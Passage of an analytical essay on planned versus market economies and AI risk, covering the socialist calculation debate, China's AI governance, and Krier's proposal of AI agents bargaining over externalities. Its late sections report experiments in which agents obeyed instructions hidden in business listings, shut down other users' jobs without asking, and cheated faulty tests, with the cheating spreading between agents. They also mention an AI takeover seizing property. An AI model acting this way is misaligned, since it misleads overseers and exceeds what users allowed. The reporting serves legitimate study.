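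Planned economies also polluted more per unit of output. In 1988 the Soviet Union emitted about four-fifths as much carbon dioxide as the United States, though most estimates put its economy at between a third and a half of the size. It therefore emitted roughly 1.6 to 2.4 times as much per unit of output. Cold winters explain some of this, so the two Germanies are a fairer comparison. In 1989 East Germany emitted about 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, five times as much as West Germany, which had nearly four times as many people.

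East Germany relied on brown coal, which contains a lot of sulphur. West Germany itself emitted about 3 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1980, before a 1983 law made power stations clean their smoke. The East German government owned the power stations, set their rules and kept pollution figures secret, and citizens couldn't vote it out, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from planning and how much from dictatorship. In *Socialist planning after the collapse of the Soviet Union* (1993), Cottrell and Cockshott argue that the Soviet model had particular faults that other forms of planning could avoid.

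### What the nuclear arms race shows

The US nuclear stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, and the Soviet stockpile at about 40,000 in 1986. American contractors profited from the arms race and lobbied for it. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but it built more warheads because its leaders feared falling behind.

Sharing an economic system did not bring peace either, and trust between governments mattered more. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. Britain, France and the United States also had nuclear weapons and a shared economic system, but they trusted each other and did not threaten one another.

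The United States and the Soviet Union reached some agreements while keeping their opposed systems. They banned most nuclear tests in 1963 and agreed in 1987 to scrap a class of missiles. The world's stock of warheads has since fallen from about 70,000 to about 12,000, mostly after the Cold War ended. AI may be harder to limit. A government that scraps a warhead saves money, but one that holds back AI gives up income as well as military power, and companies that would lose that income can lobby against any agreement to limit it.

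### Why planners might need prices

In 1920, long before anyone could judge the Soviet record, Ludwig von Mises argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* that a socialist state could not make rational economic decisions. If the state owned every mine and factory, nobody would buy or sell steel, machines or land, so these would have no market prices. Planners could count what they had but couldn't compare the costs of different ways to use it. Mises's *Human Action* (1949) gives the example of a hydroelectric power station, which is worth building only if no other source of energy costs less.

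A bridge is a simpler example. Suppose engineers can build it mainly from steel or mainly from concrete. A tonne of cement costs $100 and an hour of work costs $20.

| | Steel bridge | Concrete bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 100 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Cement | None | 500 tonnes |
| Work | 2,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
| Cost if steel is $1,000 a tonne | $140,000 | $170,000 |
| Cost if steel is $1,500 a tonne | $190,000 | $180,000 |

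Neither bridge uses less of everything, so the physical quantities alone don't show which is better. The answer depends on how badly other people need the steel, and the price measures that.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could find such prices by trial and error. For example, the board would announce a price of $1,000 for steel and tell managers to use the cheapest method at that price. If steel ran short, the board would raise the price, and at $1,500 builders would switch to concrete. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993) report in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* that leading economists after the war thought Lange had won the debate. Later followers of Mises replied that Lange had solved the problem only for an economy in which tastes and technology do not change.

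Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) shifted the argument from calculation to knowledge. Suppose steel becomes scarce because a mine has flooded or a shipyard has found new customers. A bridge builder doesn't need to know the cause, because the higher price is enough reason to use less steel. Much useful knowledge concerns one place at one moment, such as a machine standing idle or a lorry leaving half empty, and Hayek thought no central authority could ever collect it all.

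Cockshott and Cottrell (1997), in *Information and Economics*, reply to Hayek that a price often carries too little information. If steel is expensive because of a strike that will end next week, redesigning a bridge to use less of it wastes money, so the builder needs to know why the price rose. They are right, though builders in a market economy can also learn the reason from the news. A more important limit for human survival is that prices leave out externalities. Hayek explains how an economy can build bridges cheaply without a planner, but not how it can restrain a technology that endangers people who never bought it.

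### What a computer could calculate

Chile's socialist government tried to plan the economy with computers in the early 1970s. Its Cybersyn project, designed with the British consultant Stafford Beer, sent production data from factories to a central network. A coup ended it in 1973, before anyone could tell how well it would have worked. Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Allin Cottrell, an economist, have since made the most detailed case that such planning is possible.

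They would measure the cost of each product by all the work that goes into it, including the work of making its materials. Suppose a tonne of steel takes 10 hours of work and a tonne of coal, and a tonne of coal takes 3.5 hours of work and wears out a tenth of a tonne of steel equipment. Then

labour in steel = 10 + labour in coal

labour in coal = 3.5 + 0.1 × labour in steel

A tonne of steel therefore takes 15 hours of labour in all, and a tonne of coal takes 5. Planners could use the same data to calculate how much steel and coal the country must produce to meet any target for final goods. Households would still choose what to buy, and planners would make more of whatever sold well.

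The Soviet economy had about 10 million distinct products, so planners would have needed 10 million such equations. Cottrell and Cockshott calculated that the standard method would take a supercomputer of the mid-1980s about 1.5 million years. But few products have more than a hundred or so direct ingredients, so nearly all entries in the table of ingredients are zero. A method that skips the zeros and refines its answer over twenty rounds would take about 17 minutes. The first Soviet model of this kind, in 1960, covered only 157 products.

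This answers the objection that the calculations are too large, but it doesn't settle whether hours of work are a good measure of cost. If a mine floods, coal becomes scarcer, but digging a tonne in the other mines may take as long as before. Bridge builders could not then tell from the labour cost that coal was scarcer, so planners would have to discover the flood and revise the plan themselves.

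In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (June 2026), Fernández Salguero simulated economies of 150 industries under cyberattacks, corruption and shortages. The central planner did better in all 15 simulated worlds. Its average welfare loss was about 0.10, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary market and 0.27 for an improved one. But Fernández Salguero warns that the design favours the planner. In a typical world, about 41 per cent of industries have no firms and none can enter, while the planner can supply them all. The simulation also assumes that the planner never violates anyone's rights.

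*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by proving mathematically that no algorithm can determine, for every possible economy and goal, whether some use of resources would achieve the goal. That limit is real, but planners only need a good enough plan for one economy, and markets also find good solutions without solving every case.

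### Planning inside large companies

Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argued in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019) that capitalism already relies on planning. Walmart's sales are about as large as Sweden's national income, and managers and computers decide what goes where inside the company, rather than departments buying from one another at market prices. The book contrasts Walmart with Sears, an American retailer whose chairman split it into competing divisions in the late 2000s. The divisions fought over money and advertising, and Sears went bankrupt in 2018.

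Sears had other troubles, including online rivals, but Phillips and Rozworski show that planning can work on an enormous scale. But Walmart plans with prices set outside the company. It knows what a lorry costs because other companies buy lorries, and it soon finds out when shoppers can get the same goods for less elsewhere. A country run as a single company would have neither kind of information, except from foreign trade.

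Could AI supply it? Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can record knowledge that only a local manager used to have, and it can process far more information than a human head office. They model a company with N shops. Let λ be how many times more a manager's effort is worth when head office coordinates the shops. Let α be the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could earn without head office, and K the number of shops head office can handle. If the managers' knowledge is transferable, central control is certainly better when

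λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 shops and α = 0.2, central control is worthwhile if coordination makes effort about 1.2 times as valuable, provided head office can handle every shop. If head office can handle only ten, coordination has to make effort about 12 times as valuable. AI makes central control more attractive by increasing K, the number of shops head office can handle.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge could also flow from the center to local businesses. A café owner with a good AI, for example, might no longer need a franchise's head office for its knowledge of marketing and supply chains. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a firm can support sweeping conclusions about command economies. So far the evidence fits Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument better, since big chains have taken a growing share of American retailing.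 But independent sellers have had capable AI for only a few years.

### Hidden knowledge, incentives and power

More computing power doesn't help a planner who needs information that nobody has yet. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that a planner with the best AI would still lack entrepreneurs, who act on hunches that no database contains. A socialist state could let people try out new products with public money, though it would have to decide whose hunches to fund and when to stop funding them. AI could also reduce the supply of new knowledge. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which people who rely on AI agents learn less and so add less to what everyone knows. That would harm both planned and market economies.

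People may also hide what they know. A Soviet factory manager who admitted he could make 120 tonnes would get a target of 120 the next year, so he had reason to report 100. In the 1970s and early 1980s, officials in Uzbekistan exaggerated instead, and took payment for millions of tonnes of cotton that didn't exist. In China between 1958 and 1961, local officials exaggerated harvests, the government took grain based on their reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Satellites and AI would catch many such lies today, but they would be less useful against leaders who punish anyone reporting bad news.

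The last problem is the concentration of power. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (2021) warns that collecting information in one place makes it easier to concentrate authority, which risks corruption or even totalitarianism. An AI that could replace every manager's knowledge would also make the managers unnecessary, which is the loss of influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

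The calculation debate is about producing things efficiently, which matters for survival mainly because richer societies can afford more safety. Refusing to train a dangerous model takes much less knowledge than planning the production of 10 million products. A socialist government could therefore be safer even if it planned production badly, as long as its leaders wanted to stop and someone could correct them if they didn't. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that these conditions can fail, which makes it a stronger objection to socialism on this point than anything Mises or Hayek wrote.

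### What socialists now propose

In *Is AI going to kill us all?*, written for the Revolutionary Communist International, Sebastian Wittekindt (2026) doubts that AI could kill everyone. He says an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself smarter, is impossible with today's technology. He thinks models improve because companies train them on ever more data with ever more computing power, and that bottlenecks limit both. He describes AI as the product of humanity's collective labour, which a few monopolies have taken without paying for it. His organisation wants workers to take over such monopolies and run them under a common plan.

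Wittekindt's claim about data and computing power is out of date, given what Kaplan and Amodei report about better algorithms and AI's help with research. Their reports make an intelligence explosion harder to rule out, though they don't prove that one will happen. If Wittekindt is right that one can't happen, the case for taking over the AI companies is about who gets the benefits, not human survival.

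In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, Villarreal (2026) criticises this kind of scepticism on the left. He points out that AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades and that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In 2023 he guessed that machines as broadly capable as people could arrive by 2040, and he stands by that. He accepts their risks and expects a new phase of class struggle and a new economic logic. Socialists who share his forecast have to decide whether a workers' government should build such machines at all, since common ownership would not make them safe.

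Others want to keep the technology and change who owns it. *AI Socialism* (Chapman, 2026) discusses the activist Zhao Levi, who attacks the AI industry in an "Anti-AI Manifesto" but imagines machines relieving everyone of unwanted work. Levi rejects both a blanket refusal of AI and an alliance with established AI safety groups. Rejecting the alliance could hurt Levi's cause, because safety groups and socialists both want governments to have more control over AI companies.

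### China's mixture of state and market

China's government directs its AI industry more closely than the American government does, but private companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot build most of the leading models. As in solar power, the state supplies cheap finance and sets goals, and the companies compete fiercely to meet them. Under the definition of capitalism used here, the industry is largely capitalist, so it is better evidence about strong government than about socialism.

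Since August 2023, a company in China whose public chatbot could influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The tests in a 2024 technical standard mostly cover a model's output, including whether it undermines the state. A government framework issued in September 2025 also covers the risks of losing control of AI and of AI helping people make biological weapons, but companies don't have to follow it. In August 2025, the government set a target for more than 70 per cent of the country to be using AI agents and smart devices by 2027.

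The Chinese state can stop a company. In November 2020, regulators blocked the $37 billion share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. An order to slow down AI would face no antitrust suit or legislative opposition. But China's leaders want to catch up with the United States, which restricts their access to advanced chips, so they have the same reason to hurry as American officials.

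Chinese AI companies' own safety work looks no better than that of their American rivals. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety. Among the Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu got a D and Alibaba got a D−. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also got a D. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so they may not reflect what Chinese companies tell only their regulators.

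### Public ownership without a central plan

Not all socialists want a central plan. Jacobin's *Democratize AI or Make the AI Oligarchy an Inevitability* (2025) considers workers' cooperatives, state-owned companies and industrial democracy, in which employees share in running a firm. It argues that under any of them, the community could decide how to use AI and "at what pace". Aaron Benanav, whose ideas The Ideas Letter discusses, wants an economy that weighs several goals at once instead of pursuing profit or, as the Soviet Union did, output. The Ideas Letter raises the concern that even his proposal treats technology as a neutral tool to be put to better use later.

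A cooperative that built AI might still race its competitors, as the OpenAI staff's support for Altman in 2023 suggests. Workers who own an AI company gain from its growth just as investors do, while everyone bears the danger. Giving the wider public a vote in the company's decisions would help more than giving one to its staff.

Public ownership does not guarantee obedience to safety rules either. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, found that publicly owned power plants and hospitals in the United States were 9 per cent more likely than private ones to break clean air rules and 20 per cent more likely to commit serious violations. Regulators were also less likely to punish them. A public AI laboratory would need an inspector from outside the ministry that owned it, which neither Chernobyl nor East Germany's power stations had.

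Some public AI already exists. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose data and training methods anyone can inspect. It gave people an alternative to commercial models, but it was much weaker than the best of them, so it didn't slow other developers down.

A larger proposal would copy CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments have shared since 1954. If governments built the most advanced AI only in a joint laboratory, its members would have no reason to race one another and could stop development without falling behind another member. Members would have to ban such work elsewhere, including in their own companies, and the United States and China would both have to join. The laboratory would also have enormous power, so its members would need a way to stop any one of them from taking it over.

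## Whether AI agents could bargain away the harms markets miss

Socialists and supporters of a joint laboratory want public bodies to decide how far AI should go. The most hopeful case for markets is that AI could make many such central decisions unnecessary. In his 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier proposes giving everyone a personal AI agent to negotiate over externalities for them. Krier leads policy development at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

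### The Coase theorem

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can settle an externality among themselves if bargaining is easy and the law is clear about who has which rights. Suppose a factory gains 60 from polluting and 100 neighbours lose 1 each. A deal to stop would save the neighbours 100 and cost the factory 60, for a net gain of 40.

If the law lets the factory pollute, the neighbours can offer it 80 to stop. The factory is then 20 better off, and each neighbour pays 0.80 to avoid a loss of 1. If the neighbours have a right to clean air instead, the factory would have to pay them 100 for permission, which is more than polluting is worth to it, so it still stops. According to the Coase theorem, when bargaining costs nothing, people reach the most valuable outcome no matter who starts with the right.

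Now suppose it costs 0.50 to find each neighbour, agree on terms and collect the money, for a total of 50. The deal is worth only 40, so nobody makes it. The table compares each case with a baseline of no pollution and no payments.

| Starting right | Bargaining is free | Bargaining costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The factory may pollute | Pollution stops. Factory +80, neighbours −80 | Pollution continues. Factory +60, neighbours −100 |
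| The neighbours have a right to clean air | No pollution. Both 0 | No pollution. Both 0 |

The starting right always decides who pays. When bargaining is expensive, it also decides whether the pollution stops.

### What Krier proposes

Transaction costs are the costs of finding people, negotiating with them and enforcing the agreement. Krier expects AI agents to cut them to almost nothing, and *The Coasean Singularity?*, a survey by economists, also predicts a dramatic fall. In one of Krier's examples, a family's agent knows that their child has asthma and posts a price for driving a diesel truck down their street. Suppose 30 households ask for 10 cents each and a detour costs the truck $2. Using the street would cost $3, so the truck's agent takes the detour. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the agents can drop the price to zero and clear the road.

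Krier thinks agents would help poor people most when they act together. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could agree on a joint price almost instantly. He would also have governments or charities fund a basic agent for anyone who can't afford one. On matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, each person would get an equal vote, regardless of how much they could pay.

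Someone still has to decide whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Krier calls this a "constitutional choice". He would begin with the rights that courts have built up over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics. He admits that a poor farmer who needs cash might sell a right to clean air cheaply, even if the pollution does him great harm.

Agents could enforce most small deals by holding the money until both sides kept their promises, and by recording who broke them. If a delivery company refused to pay, a court would have to force it to. Krier therefore still wants a state, but one that guarantees the rules rather than planning the details.

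### Problems that cheaper bargaining leaves

Some people will refuse a good deal in the hope of a better one. If a developer needs every homeowner's consent to put up an ugly building, the last to sign can demand most of the profit. Krier suggests a bargaining club, in which homeowners privately enter the least they would accept and software makes the developer a single offer. Krier says nobody gains by exaggerating, because everyone gets the same price.

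That is true of most members but not of the one whose number sets the price. If three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, the common price must be at least $30,000. But if the third owner claimed a minimum of $45,000 and the developer was willing to pay $135,000 in total, each owner would get $45,000.

To discourage absurd demands, Krier would charge owners a regular tax on whatever price they demand. At 2 per cent, an owner who demanded $10 million would owe $200,000 a year. People who blocked a project would also have to compensate those who would have gained from it. Both measures might work, but they aren't voluntary, so they need a government strong enough to impose them on people who refuse.

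Paying for a public good is harder still. In the factory example, if one neighbour drops out, the other 99 still offer 79.20 and the factory still accepts, so the one who dropped out gets clean air for free. Agents could solve this with a contract that takes effect only if everyone pays, but then anyone can claim to mind the smoke less than they do and ask for a discount.

George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when people can hide how much they value a public good and can refuse to take part, the chance of reaching even a clearly worthwhile deal can fall towards zero as the group grows. Faster negotiation doesn't remove this problem, because an agent that serves its owner will hide what the owner would want to hide. This problem is a strong objection to Krier's proposal, which matters most when many people are involved.

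*An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists by Hadfield and Koh (2025), points out another danger. People may program their agents to be stubborn, because a negotiator who seems less eager for a deal often gets better terms. Suppose the factory's agent refuses to accept less than 90, and the neighbours' agents refuse to pay more than 70. Either instruction would have won a larger share against a flexible opponent, but together they prevent a deal worth 40.

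### Rules for an economy of agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents trading with one another to form a new layer of the economy, probably by accident. They worry about its permeability, meaning how easily trouble among the agents could spread to everyone else. They cite as a warning the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped cause a sudden collapse in share prices. To limit the spread, regulators could test agents in closed markets first or give them a separate currency. But no single company or government controls the permeability of the whole system, so limiting it is also a collective action problem.

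Their designs also address fraud. If the factory had to compensate everyone its smoke harmed, one person could invent 200 neighbours and collect 200 payments. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each agent represents a different person, for example through an iris scan. They would also give agents tamper-evident records of past dealings and use other agents to detect misconduct faster than people can.

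More capable agents tend to win better deals for their owners. A reader on the Cosmos Institute's site, which published Krier's essay, objected that the rich would therefore keep their advantage, and that a powerful agent might cheat the payment system or bribe whoever enforced the rules. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a partial answer from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Everyone would receive the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power. The auction would be fair if nobody preferred another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. They acknowledge that a better agent could still use the same budget more cleverly.

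Courts need someone to hold responsible when an agent breaks a contract. Hadfield and Koh describe two options. The law could require every agent to have a registered person or company behind it, although courts are reluctant to make people pay for actions they couldn't foresee. Or it could treat the agent as a legal person, like a company, with assets of its own that a court could seize.

### How agents have traded in experiments

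For *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues built a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own AI agent. The customers' agents bought things such as Mexican food for customers who wanted particular dishes and amenities. A customer's score was the value of the order minus its price, and an order that missed any requirement had no value.

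When the system showed each agent the three best-matching businesses, the strongest models came close to the highest possible score. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also accepted the first offer at least 60 per cent of the time, so a business could gain more by answering quickly than by improving its food. Some weaker models sent all their payments to businesses that hid instructions in their descriptions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every trick.

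Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may shop better. The larger limitation is that none of the sales harmed third parties. The experiment therefore tests whether agents can match buyers with sellers, which Krier's proposal requires, but not whether they can reach settlements over externalities.

An experiment by Imas, an economist, and Krishnan, a blogger, is closer to bargaining without a marketplace. Each agent started with one good, wanted another and had to find partners to swap with. This worked in very small groups, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of the trades succeeded. Adding a central planner helped only slightly. When allowed to issue IOUs, the agents never used them as money, although they could explain why money would help. Once Imas and Krishnan set up an exchange with money and prices, every agent got what it wanted. The experiment was deliberately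 simple, but it suggests that capable agents won't necessarily invent the institutions they need.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares giving each person their own agent with having one agent act for everyone. In one of its four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers had to share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams of separate agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while a single shared agent achieved 64 per cent. In the larger teams, many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of 4 to 10 per cent in teams of 16. Agents built on OpenAI and Qwen models often shut down or shrank other people's jobs without asking.

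In another setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. One user's special request almost always reached the agent placing the order, but the agent ordered before reading it in a third to a half of cases. Stopping agents from ordering while they had unread messages fixed most of the failures. In a simulated clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from about 71 to 95 per cent, above the single agent's 84 per cent.

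These results are evidence against the idea that agents will cooperate well simply because they can communicate easily. They are weaker evidence about bargaining with prices, because no researcher owned a share of the computing budget that an agent could have sold. Also, a single agent that can read the wishes of 16 people might not be able to do the same for 16 million.

Krier also relies on computers to check quickly and cheaply whether agents keep their promises. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when such a check is flawed. He gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail and only forbidden tricks would pass. In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94 per cent of agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted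 the work.

Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who then saw the rejected work cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents cut cheating in the networks from 30 to 12 per cent after three rounds. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test every time.

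Trucks' agents might likewise teach one another how to fool a pollution sensor. But about four-fifths of Vaid's agents used one OpenAI model, and he usually planted the first cheat himself. The agents also had no money or customers to lose. In a real market, cheating agents could face heavier penalties if they were caught, and Vaid recommends hidden tests that agents can't prepare for.

### Bargaining over human survival

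Krier doesn't claim his system can price everything. A terrorist who wants to release a plague won't accept payment to stop, and he thinks the state must forbid anything that could threaten civilisation. Extinction would also leave nobody to compensate. People can accept money in advance for taking a risk, as workers in dangerous jobs do, but doing this for a risk of extinction would require the consent of eight billion people.

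Suppose a company expects to earn $100 billion from a model that has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Going by Charles Jones's figures, avoiding such a risk is worth about $100,000 to each American, or $34 trillion in total. If the company is allowed to proceed without their consent, Americans could in principle pay it about $300 each not to. If people have a right not to face the risk, the company would owe Americans alone $34 trillion, so it would not proceed.

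In theory, nobody builds the model in either case. In practice, each American would rather let the others pay the $300. If they did raise the money, other companies would have a reason to start equally dangerous projects and wait for an offer. So who holds the right at the start matters far more than how fast agents can negotiate, and Krier leaves that question to politics. If a government gave people the right to refuse and enforced it, they would be protected even without agents.

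Future people can't bargain. If 90 of the factory's 100 neighbours were not yet born, the 10 living ones would lose only 10 in total, so they wouldn't offer the 60 needed to stop the pollution. An AI agent could bargain for the unborn, but only with money that living people chose to give it.

Bargaining also depends on secure property rights. One reader of *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* pointed out that an AI takeover could crush governments and seize everything, including any payments the two sides had agreed on. Miller agreed that property rights aren't strong enough to solve AI risk. The threat of losing a deposit may deter a company from breaking a safety agreement, but it wouldn't deter an AI that could take the deposit by force.

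In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi thinks this danger would shrink if AI systems owned property, because they would then have something to lose in a rebellion. If they robbed humans, each would also have to fear being robbed next. In a 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he argues that AI systems would come to rely on the property system and so would not want to undermine it by killing people or stealing from them.

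This gives AI systems a reason to protect property in general, but they might treat human property as an exception. European settlers in North America took land from its inhabitants while respecting one another's titles to it. AI systems could distinguish themselves from humans at least as easily as the settlers distinguished themselves from the inhabitants. Machines that own property could also outbid people for land and energy, as Korinek and Stiglitz feared.

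### What cheap bargaining could still improve

Krier replies that the technology behind these agents could make governments better at jobs that markets can't do. It could audit public spending, detect bribery and help millions of people with a small interest in a law to organise against a few companies with a large one. The companies would have agents too, but they can already afford lobbyists, so making it easier to organise should help the public more. Krier admits that rulers may still break their promises, because no higher authority can enforce a deal.

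AI could also help with monitoring. In a plan for ARIA, a British government research agency, Obadia (2026) describes agents that would "cheaply mobilise, negotiate, and verify" for people. Forethought likewise expects AI to help groups hold one another to account. In an agreement to slow AI development, for example, an AI inspector could read each company's computing records and report only whether it had stayed within the limit. Companies would then have one less reason to refuse inspection, because rivals would learn nothing else about them.

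Agents may be able to make promises that people can't. Hadfield and Koh describe work on programs that read each other's code before acting. In the simple AI race between two companies, each could hand its decision to a program that waits if the other company's program is identical and races if it isn't. If both use this program, both wait. A company that switched to a program that always races would set off a race and end up worse off, so neither has a reason to switch. But this works only if the program controls what the company does. Managers could submit the cooperative program and still train a model in secret on other computers.

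Difficulty in checking what the other is doing, rather than the expense of negotiating, keeps the United States and China from a treaty on AI. Unlike illegal CFC production, a secret training run leaves no trace in the air. AI inspectors could make cheating easier to detect if both governments let them into their data centres and trusted the inspectors' developers.
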